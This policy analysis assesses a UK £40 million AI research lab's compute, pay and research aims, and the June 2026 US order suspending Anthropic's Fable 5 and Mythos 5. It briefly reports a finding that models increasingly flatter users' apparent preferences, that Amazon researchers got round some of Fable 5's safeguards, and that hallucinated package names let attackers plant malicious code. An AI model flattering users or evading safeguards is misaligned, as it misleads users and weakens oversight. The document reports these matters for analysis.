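The lab's yearly allowance is equivalent to running 228 chips continuously for a year. Isambard-AI has 5,400 Grace Hopper chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor, according to *UK Sovereign AI* by Hazell (2026), who works for the centre that runs it. Running continuously, those chips could supply 47.3 million GPU hours a year. The lab's allowance is 4.2% of that total, or a slightly larger share once maintenance time is subtracted from the total.

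Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. That was 7,600 times as many as the lab had, and OpenAI could have used up the lab's computing allowance for a year in about 70 minutes.

These comparisons treat every chip as an H100, but the work done in a GPU hour depends on the chip. The AIRR includes Intel and AMD chips as well as Nvidia's, and Nvidia's newer GB200 does about two and a half times the work of an H100 by Epoch's measure. EPSRC did not specify which chips the promised hours would be on. The government plans to add a £750 million supercomputer to the AIRR in 2030, so the lab's last two years of hours could provide much more computing than its first two, if an hour on the new machine still counts as one hour.

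Published training runs are a better guide than fleet sizes to what the lab could do with its allowance. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training the model took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The lab's allowance would cover that in 17 months, just within the 3 million hours that EPSRC offered for the first 18. DeepSeek's total left out its earlier research and trial runs, so it covers only the computing needed to train such a model once the method is known.

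DeepSeek's figures also give a conversion rate for models whose developers publish no GPU hours. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

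Dividing the total number of operations by 2.788 million GPU hours gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU hour, a third of an H100's top speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers did much of the computation in faster 8-bit arithmetic, and a university team might well get fewer operations from each GPU hour.

| Model | GPU hours | Years of the lab's allowance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8m, reported | 1.4 |
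| Meta's Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 31m, reported | 15 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | 2.5m, calculated | 1.3 |
| Apertus, largest version, by Swiss universities (2025) | 5.3m, calculated | 2.7 |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | about 420m, calculated | 210 |
| A 2026 frontier model, on the assumptions below | about 380m | 190 |

The Kimi K2 row uses 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, and the Apertus row uses 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The figure for Grok 4 is based on a published Epoch estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and better use of the chips could lower it by a third or more. I have no training figure for 2026 as good as DeepSeek's, so for the last row I assumed that a company gives a tenth of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet to a single run for 90 days.

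Even if the lab used all six years of its hours on a single run, it would fall short of the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The lab's twelve million hours come to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The allowance is much more adequate for experiments. Researchers often test ideas on models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that DeepMind popularised in 2022. At that ratio and with DeepSeek's efficiency, training a model with 1 billion parameters takes about 100 GPU hours, one with 7 billion about 5,000, and one with 70 billion about 500,000. In a year the lab could train about 20,000 of the smallest models, 400 of the middle size or four of the largest. A less efficient team that could train only half as many would still have enough for a serious research programme.

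### Start-ups and public programmes

EPSRC told bidders to avoid what frontier developers were already doing, so private start-ups looking for alternatives to today's language models are closer rivals to the lab than OpenAI is. The best known in Britain is Ineffable Intelligence, founded in London by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. Silver wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of from human text. The company's first funding round was roughly $1 billion, according to press reports, or about 19 times the lab's grant. Hazell lists the company among the first to receive support from the Sovereign AI fund, so the government has backed both it and the lab.

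Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised a similar sum in March 2026, the month EPSRC opened its call. His Paris company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Some companies of this kind started with less than a billion dollars. Liquid AI, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and designs alternatives to the standard language-model architecture, raised $250 million in late 2024. Sakana AI in Tokyo, which borrows ideas from evolution, began that year with $30 million, less than the British lab's grant.

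Start-ups usually expect to spend a funding round within two or three years, so the gap in yearly spending is proportionally wider than the gap between these totals. But their investors eventually want a product, while the lab can spend six years on work that may never become one.

The lab looks rather well funded compared with other public programmes. The US National Science Foundation has typically given each of its National AI Research Institutes about $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year, less than half the British lab's annual funding. Canada launched its national AI strategy in 2017 with C$125 million over five years, mainly for three institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. An equal split would have given each about C$8 million a year, around £5 million, though provinces and companies added more.

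Some newer schemes are larger. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years, half of it from Nvidia, to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build open models for science. That is about $30 million a year, more than three times the lab's annual grant.

Switzerland's joint university AI initiative reported access to more than 20 million GPU hours a year on Alps, a national supercomputer built with the same type of chip as Isambard-AI. That is ten times the British lab's allowance, although some 800 researchers share it. The Swiss used part of that time to train Apertus, an open language model that is useful but well behind the frontier. A country that mainly wanted its own model would do better to copy the Swiss and spend more on computing. Britain's offer makes more sense as a way to pay a small group of people to think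 and run experiments.

The lab's grant is also modest compared with Britain's other AI spending. Hazell reports that DSIT and UKRI put £36 million into Zenith, an upgrade of the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge. That is nearly as much as the lab's £40 million over six years.

### Researchers' pay

The £40 million looks weakest when compared with what frontier developers pay their staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The lab's yearly grant would cover six such awards, not counting salaries. In an extreme case, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years, nearly five times what the government was offering the whole lab over six years.

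British universities typically pay postdoctoral researchers £40,000 to £50,000 a year and professors roughly £100,000. EPSRC has suggested that partners might top up salaries, which could help with a few appointments but could not close the pay gap with frontier developers across a whole staff.

Low pay makes the money go further. The second research grant has a full cost of £8 million a year. If a postdoctoral researcher costs £130,000 a year, including pension, overheads and a share of the buildings, the grant would pay for about 60 of them and nothing else. If it also covers professors' time, software engineers and managers, it would pay for perhaps 40 or 50.

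Including ten doctoral students, the lab would have about four chips per person. OpenAI had around 4,000 employees at the end of 2025 and more than 400 chips for each. The comparison is crude, because many of those employees were not researchers and many of the chips were serving customers, but a gap of about a hundred to one per person better reflects what a scientist has to work with than 7,600 to one.

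Researchers move to industry for the money, but also because those who want to work on large models have to go where the chips are. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in its North American data took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that the average industry model in 2021 was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Four chips each will not be enough to keep those researchers, but they may be enough for someone whose ideas do not need large models yet and who would rather publish than sign a confidentiality agreement.

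### Can a small budget produce an important idea?

EPSRC never meant the lab to train a frontier model, so the lab does not need a budget large enough for that. The stronger criticism of its £40 million is that research itself has become expensive.

The companies' own budgets support this second complaint. In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on running models for users and $1 billion on research computing, according to Epoch AI. Most of the training money did not go into the final versions of released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong. Three companies are a small sample, but if most research computing goes on experiments, the frontier developers outspend the lab on the work it was set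 up to do.

A good idea may also show little benefit when tested on a small model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tries to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the effect. Together, those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the total was still below a hundredfold after adding others from the literature.

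Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models but enormous in very large ones, so a lab limited to small models might have tried it, seen a slight improvement and moved on.

But the same study suggests a way round the problem. Gundlach and colleagues, who were based at MIT, trained both designs at several small sizes and compared how fast each improved with size. They could measure the difference without a frontier-scale run. The British lab could test a new design in the same way, with far more computing power than most university groups have. However, improvement rates measured on small models do not always hold at larger sizes. The lab could usefully check them with four 70-billion-parameter runs a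 year, if it were willing to use its whole allowance.

There is some precedent for important AI research that used little compute. The larger transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, which were much slower than today's. That is 672 GPU hours, or about three hours' worth of the lab's allowance. However, the researchers worked at Google, where they had colleagues and spare machines to draw on, and the 672 hours exclude their failed attempts.

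Universities have produced influential methods with less money. Stanford researchers developed direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on people's judgements of its answers, and tested it in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Meta used it a year later to train Llama 3. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton developed Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation to process long texts. Their largest model had about 3 billion parameters. Nvidia and the Israeli company AI21 have since combined Mamba with transformers in much larger models.

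Famous successes are a biased sample, since nobody keeps a list of small experiments that failed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is more systematic. It lists 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing power each took to develop. About half would have been possible with a strict limit of either eight H100s or the computing power used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The lab would have the equivalent of 228 chips, so on this evidence it could have developed well over half of the innovations.

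That is the best evidence against the claim that £40 million is too little to matter, but it has limits. Having enough computing power to run an experiment doesn't mean the lab would have been the first to think of it. Barnett also found that the computing needed for the more demanding innovations had doubled each year, while the lab's allowance stays flat. If the trend continues, the successor to an experiment that uses a tenth of the yearly allowance in 2026 will need more than the whole allowance in 2030. His list also covers refinements to the kind of model that companies already build, whereas EPSRC asked for something more radical, for which there is no comparable list.

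Hazell recounts that at London Tech Week in June, Matt Harris of Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that Britain would not outspend the largest technology companies but could "out-strategise them". His company built Isambard-AI and has an interest in the strategy. He is right that a small budget can work if it goes to questions that rich companies ignore, but it works badly if one of them notices the same question, because that company can give each researcher a hundred times as many chips.

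The £40 million is probably enough to find and test an important idea, but too little to keep many of the researchers who might come up with one. It is also too little to prove a new design at the scale of frontier models. A training run the size of Llama 3.1's would take about 65% of Isambard-AI for a year, and one the size of Grok 4's would take the whole machine for nine years. For runs of that size, the lab would need either a much larger commitment from the government or help from a company that already has the chips.

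## The research aims the government named, and whether companies were neglecting them

A lab that cannot outspend frontier developers needs to work on problems they have neglected. Ministers suggested it tackle AI models' false statements, poor memory and erratic reasoning. These were real flaws in March 2026, but companies were already working hard on all of them. There is a stronger case that companies were neglecting some of the more radical ways of fixing them.

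### What applicants could propose

In its press release, the UK government gave "hallucinations, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning" as examples of longstanding problems that ambitious research might solve. The summary at the top referred to "short memory" instead of unreliable memory. These are different faults, because a system can hold little at once without losing or garbling what it holds.

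In its funding call, EPSRC referred only to "structural limitations of current systems", without naming any of the three flaws. It told applicants on UKRI's website that it was "not specifying research priorities" beyond novel, fundamental AI development. Its reasons were that the field is broad and that it wanted approaches suited to both current and future needs. A bidder could propose, for example, a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, or a system that learns by acting instead of by reading.

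EPSRC's call asked for work that commercial labs were not pursuing, and its main restriction was that bids should not duplicate "areas of emphasis in industrial frontier AI labs". A conventional project on hallucinations could easily have failed that test. Ministers were therefore promoting the lab by citing problems that the call gave applicants some reason to avoid, unless they had an unusual approach.

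Some news sites treated the examples as a fixed agenda. Digital Watch's *UK to launch new lab for breakthrough AI research* wrongly reported that the lab "will focus on" the three flaws. Griffin (2026), in *UK Opens £40M AI Lab to Crack Hallucinations and Reasoning Flaws*, added that commercial labs had largely treated them as "acceptable trade-offs". The two labs that EPSRC chose in June instead emphasised new approaches. These included open-source AI for ordinary computers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *School of Informatics researchers part of new research lab*, and tools that go beyond large language models, according to Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*.

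### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. The best-known recent explanation is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

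They trace such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a huge amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model learns spelling well because spelling follows regular patterns. If the training text rarely or never gives a person's birthday, the model can still learn that a date belongs in the sentence, but because birthdays follow no pattern, it has no good way to pick the right one out of 365.

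Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing writing with marking. They imagined a quiz in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and used the model as the marker: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in marking − V/E − δ

Here V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong responses. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays V/E is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that can't tell real birthdays from invented ones must therefore write many invented ones. The same mathematics gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of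 birthdays wrong.

That result applies to models that have only been pretrained. Developers then train them further to be helpful and accurate, and could teach them to admit ignorance during this stage, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading, and the tenth could give some credit for admitting uncertainty.

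They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If the model is instructed to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so guessing raises its expected score only when its confidence is above 90%. For any confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

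| Response | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini ranks above the newer model on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. If the leaderboard also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and the newer model −4.

The explanation is convenient for OpenAI because it attributes the problem to tests that the whole industry uses. Companies can still choose not to reward guessing, and OpenAI's newer model gave almost two-thirds fewer wrong answers with accuracy only two points lower. Griffin's phrase about acceptable trade-offs is partly true of the years when developers chased accuracy scores, but companies had clearly started to change their approach before the British government announced its lab.

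University researchers had also been working on the problem. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a method in *Nature* for detecting when a model is making something up. They ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and treat disagreement as a warning. The method catches errors that vary, like Kalai's three birthdays, but misses a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

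The newest models guess much less. The testing company Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, which it calls the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% in November 2025, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best model when the test launched that month, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now lists two versions of Gemini 4 at 4%. The company removed some questions in October 2026, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

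A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, and the model with the most correct answers still often answers wrongly instead of declining. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, is therefore around 57%.

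Hallucinations also persist more in some kinds of work than others. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a paper by Stanford researchers, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original experiments, from 2023, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Recent models rarely invented references, though some still did. Invented software packages and errors in niche subjects had become less common but had not gone away.

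Packages are ready-made code that programmers download by name. If a model recommends one that does not exist, a criminal can publish malicious code under that name for someone to install. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models with almost 40,000 attempts each. Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% in 2024. The best rate had therefore not improved in two years, although the five models did not include the most powerful ones of late 2026.

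### Memory

A language model has two kinds of memory. The context window is the text it can use while writing an answer, including the user's question, any documents and its own earlier replies. The weights are the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training, and they hold the model's general knowledge and skills.

The context window has a fixed limit. Some models accept a million tokens or more, roughly the length of seven or eight novels, but a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. The weights don't change after training ends. If a nurse tells a chatbot on Monday that the hospital has changed a procedure, the chatbot won't have that information in a new conversation on Tuesday unless other software saved it and added it to the window.

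Companies have made good progress on getting models to use their context windows. In 2023 researchers found that models often missed a fact in the middle of a long text, even when they could find the same fact at the beginning or end. Queen and Zou classify that weakness as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remains in current models. Models' difficulty following instructions spread over several turns of a conversation has weakened but not expired.

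The usual way round frozen weights is to let a model keep notes. These can help a weaker model a lot, even when another model wrote them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave AI agents an external store of lessons from earlier attempts and tested them on 97 tasks. Mistral Large, a French model, passed 6.4% of the tasks on a single attempt without memory and 17% with the better of two memory designs. With notes built up by Claude Sonnet 5, it passed 28.9%, more than the 24.8% Sonnet passed without notes.

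The notes helped less with consistency. With the design that reached 17%, Mistral Large repeated a success on the next attempt only 65% of the time. With the other design, it did so 88% of the time, but its pass rate reached only 10.3%.

Continual learning would go further by letting a model learn from experience, changing its weights as it works. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites old knowledge. Lin and colleagues, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, measured this forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After they taught a model new facts in the ordinary way, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 89%. When they changed only the small set of memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as much and the score fell by 11%.

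In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write notes on a passage, trained it on those notes, and rewarded it for notes that led to better answers later. Without the passage in view, the model answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. It still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

*Nested Learning* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, proposes a more basic change. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that update at different speeds. Some parts change quickly to take in new information, and others change slowly to preserve what the model has already learned. The researchers built an architecture called Hope on this principle and reported better continual learning and reasoning over long texts. They describe forgetting as a natural result of compressing information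 into a network of limited size, and call their work a roadmap.

Google's project counts against the claim that companies avoid this kind of research. Its researchers questioned the standard design and worked on a flaw that ministers named, and the project came out about three months before EPSRC opened its call. It does not show that companies have solved the problem, and the models they sell still rely mainly on long context windows and saved notes.

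### Reasoning

A model with unpredictable reasoning may give different answers to the same question or fail when an irrelevant detail changes.

A model's answers can vary between runs because the software usually picks each token at random, favouring those to which the model assigns a higher probability. A different token early on can change the rest of a calculation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three instead of one. Models process text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so they do not directly receive the letters they have to count.

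A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even with its randomness switched off. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times in this way and got 80 different replies (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The replies varied because servers group requests into batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. After the researchers rewrote the relevant operations, all 1,000 replies matched. This consistency helps engineers find faults, but the model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

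*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Apple researchers, showed how fragile language models' reasoning could be. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant details like this cut models' accuracy by up to 65%.

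Companies responded mainly by training models to work through problems before answering. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) describes giving a model problems with checkable answers, letting it write out long attempts and rewarding those that reach the correct answer. On problems from an American mathematics competition, one version's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71% during this training. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%, so single attempts still went wrong quite often on problems the model could usually solve.

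Reasoning has improved a great deal since then. Queen and Zou retested nine published claims about reasoning and found that five no longer held. Newer models have largely stopped failing at tasks such as counting letters and doing arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases. But Claude Sonnet 5 was still inconsistent in mid-2026. In *Learning on the Job*, it passed 24.8% of tasks on a single attempt without notes, but only 11.5% on all four attempts. The second figure matters more to a business that needs the same job done correctly every day.

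Models can also change an answer because a user objects to it. Queen and Zou found that current models seldom abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, though older models often did. *SPINE* (2026) addresses the related case of a user who keeps pressing the model over many turns.

### Whether scaling has been reducing the flaws

Ministers promised research that would rethink how developers build AI "rather than simply scaling up existing systems". Scaling means making a model larger and training it on more data with more computing power, without changing its basic design. OpenAI explains that errors in spelling and bracket matching disappear with scale because both follow consistent patterns.

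Scale also helps a model store more facts. Earlier in 2026, when GPT-5.5 was among the newest models, the best accuracy Artificial Analysis recorded on a test of this was 57%. Claude Fable 5.2 now reaches 79% on a version of the test that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Developers seldom publish the size of their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this gain came from scale rather than better data and training.

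A model's size affects whether it admits ignorance much less than it affects how much the model knows. Gemini 3 Pro had better factual knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but the same hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model with about 1.7 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a phone. It has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8%, probably because it declines most hard questions. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. Judging confidence correctly takes much less computing power than knowing the answer.

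The best single case against relying on scaling alone is DeepSeek's letter counting. DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the letters in "DEEPSEEK" and DeepSeek-V3 did not, although the two models are the same size and share a pretrained base. The difference came from further training, in which DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning its way to correct answers. R1 spells the word out before counting its letters.

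Supporters of scaling can reasonably argue that R1 is an example of scaling something new, since reasoning models use more computing power for each answer and companies have greatly increased what they spend on this kind of training. But someone first had to find a method that improved with more computing power, and DeepSeek's result shows that a bigger base model was not necessary.

Queen and Zou provide the widest evidence of progress. Of their 50 findings, 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened. Three had become stronger, including models' tendency to give more praise to whatever the user seems to prefer. Their study is also the least helpful in explaining the progress, because newer models differ from older ones in size, data, training and the software around them.

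EPSRC was therefore right that scaling alone would not fix these flaws. But most of the improvement that researchers can trace came from companies changing how they trained, tested and equipped the same basic type of model, so progress did not require a new kind of AI.

### Where companies had left room

Companies have good reason to fix flaws that annoy their customers, but they have reasons to prefer some fixes to others. A change to training or to the surrounding software can go into the next release. A new architecture means starting again with an untested design, on chips and code tuned for transformers, and good results from small models may not hold in large ones. New learning rules, which change how a network adjusts its weights, have the same drawbacks. A company under pressure to release a model every few months may well put off such work even if its scientists think it promising.

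This makes underinvestment plausible but hard to prove, because no frontier developer publishes how much it spends on alternatives to the transformer, and companies keep many of their results secret. Google had published *Nested Learning*, and start-ups such as Liquid AI, Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs were building businesses on different designs or ways of learning. Few promising areas would therefore have qualified if EPSRC's phrase "not currently pursued by commercial AI labs" meant that no company was working on them. Its other condition, that the lab should not duplicate what frontier labs emphasise, was more realistic. It rules out work on better chatbot training, but new architectures and learning rules meet it fairly easily.

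A new architecture would not necessarily cure hallucinations. The proof by Kalai and colleagues applies to any model trained to fit the patterns of a large body of text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts one word at a time. A lab that replaced the transformer but kept the same training goal would face the same problem with rare facts, so it would also have to train the model to respond differently when it lacks a fact. The case for a new architecture is stronger for memory, because frozen weights and a limited context window are features of how current systems work.

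Testing was another, less glamorous opening for a public lab. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise confident errors, but a company that makes its model more cautious can fall in the accuracy rankings while its rivals keep guessing. A public lab has no product to rank and could push for better tests without much computing power. However, Artificial Analysis already penalises wrong answers, so this area was not entirely neglected, and a benchmark is less directly related to EPSRC's aim of changing how people build models.

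The pace of change was a good reason for EPSRC to leave the three flaws out of its call. Queen and Zou found that most of the published weaknesses they tested had disappeared or substantially faded within 15 months. The lab was to run for six years, so a team organised around faults listed in March 2026 could have lost much of its subject before the second grant began to produce results.

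## June 2026: a lost foreign model and the argument over what sovereignty requires

On 12 June 2026, before the UK government had announced who would run the lab, the American company Anthropic suddenly withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer in the world, including those in Britain, after an order from the US government. Hazell, writing while the models were still down, called it "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, but ministers, MPs and companies now had a real case to argue over. It can also be used to test what a research lab could do about such a loss.

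### The order and the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The models share the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21pm in Washington on Friday 12 June (10:21pm in London), the company received a letter barring any foreign national from accessing the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this covered people inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

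Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although the department had not told it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that weaker models could do the same work, but it strengthened the safeguards before the model returned. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, noted that the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models, and that some people saw the order as further punishment.

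On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The risk extended beyond Anthropic, as OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 to only a few approved customers at the US government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

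### The British reaction

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the first weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that one source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of that. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for particular allies, and they eventually lifted them for everyone.

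Ministers used the episode to argue for policies they already had. Narayan told City AM's readers that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain", and argued that this showed the country needed more sovereign capability. Peter Kyle, the business secretary, wanted faster domestic innovation. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also quoted Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, who said national security was now more about "code than cannons" and blamed British regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

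Some accounts of the damage were hard to believe, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost it, and The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that hospitals and financial firms had built it into their work. Neither named a hospital, and most users could go back to the model they had used the week before. The loss was therefore small, but the precedent was more serious, because a later order could last much longer and cover models that organisations had relied on for years.

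It also exposed a weakness in the government's earlier approach, since an understanding with Anthropic could not bind the US Commerce Department. In October 2025 Lord Vallance had told Parliament that Britain had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere partly "to ensure resilient access" to their models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

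By July the withdrawal had become a standard argument in Parliament. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reported that Onwurah's committee wanted an overall plan for technological sovereignty. According to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026), Onwurah presented the committee's findings to the Commons on 9 July and called the American decision a "watershed moment" that proved a kill switch existed. She still complained, as she had in March, that there were too many definitions of sovereignty for businesses to know what the government would back.

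### The hardware plan

Kendall published DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) on 8 June, the opening day of London Tech Week, an annual industry conference. The plan was the government's largest sovereignty announcement that month, but it came four days before the order and so was not a response to it. It sets out support worth just over £1.1 billion, most of it for a single machine.

| Part of the plan | Amount |
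|---|---|
| A new supercomputer for the AIRR, due in 2030 | £750m |
| Help for companies designing and testing AI chips | £120m |
| Training for chip engineers and researchers | £80m |
| British Business Bank investment in a fund for hardware companies | up to £150m |

Of the £750 million, £400 million is for specialised chips. DSIT would spend £150 million of that through an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. The commitment lets a start-up show investors that it has a customer before its chip is finished. This first purchase would be for inference chips, which run trained models, and the other £250 million would buy further designs as they matured.

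According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, DSIT had already announced £100 million of the advance commitment, and only £45 million of the skills funding was new. The same announcement doubled the AIRR computing time available to companies backed by the Sovereign AI fund, which means more competition for the machines the research lab would use.

Kendall wrote in the plan's foreword that Britain would not try to copy every part of the global supply chain. In line with this, the measures pay for design, testing and purchasing but rely on a network of partners for manufacturing, so a British chip company could become much stronger and still need a foreign factory. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor, leads the hardware fund.

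The plan would not have helped anyone who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June. More chips in Bristol or Cambridge help in such an emergency only if Britain also has a good model it is free to run on them.

### Leverage and its limits

At London Tech Week, Narayan argued that sovereignty does not require owning every layer of AI, from chips to applications. Hazell reports that he wanted Britain to have enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter for security, prosperity and human dignity. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, Kendall described this aim as "building the best as well as using the best". Baroness Lloyd was the most specific, telling the Lords after the withdrawal that Britain would bring to the table "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

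The theory that leverage makes Washington hesitate did poorly in an early test in June. Britain got no exemption, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors used all over the world. Ministers regard the institute as one of the country's best assets.

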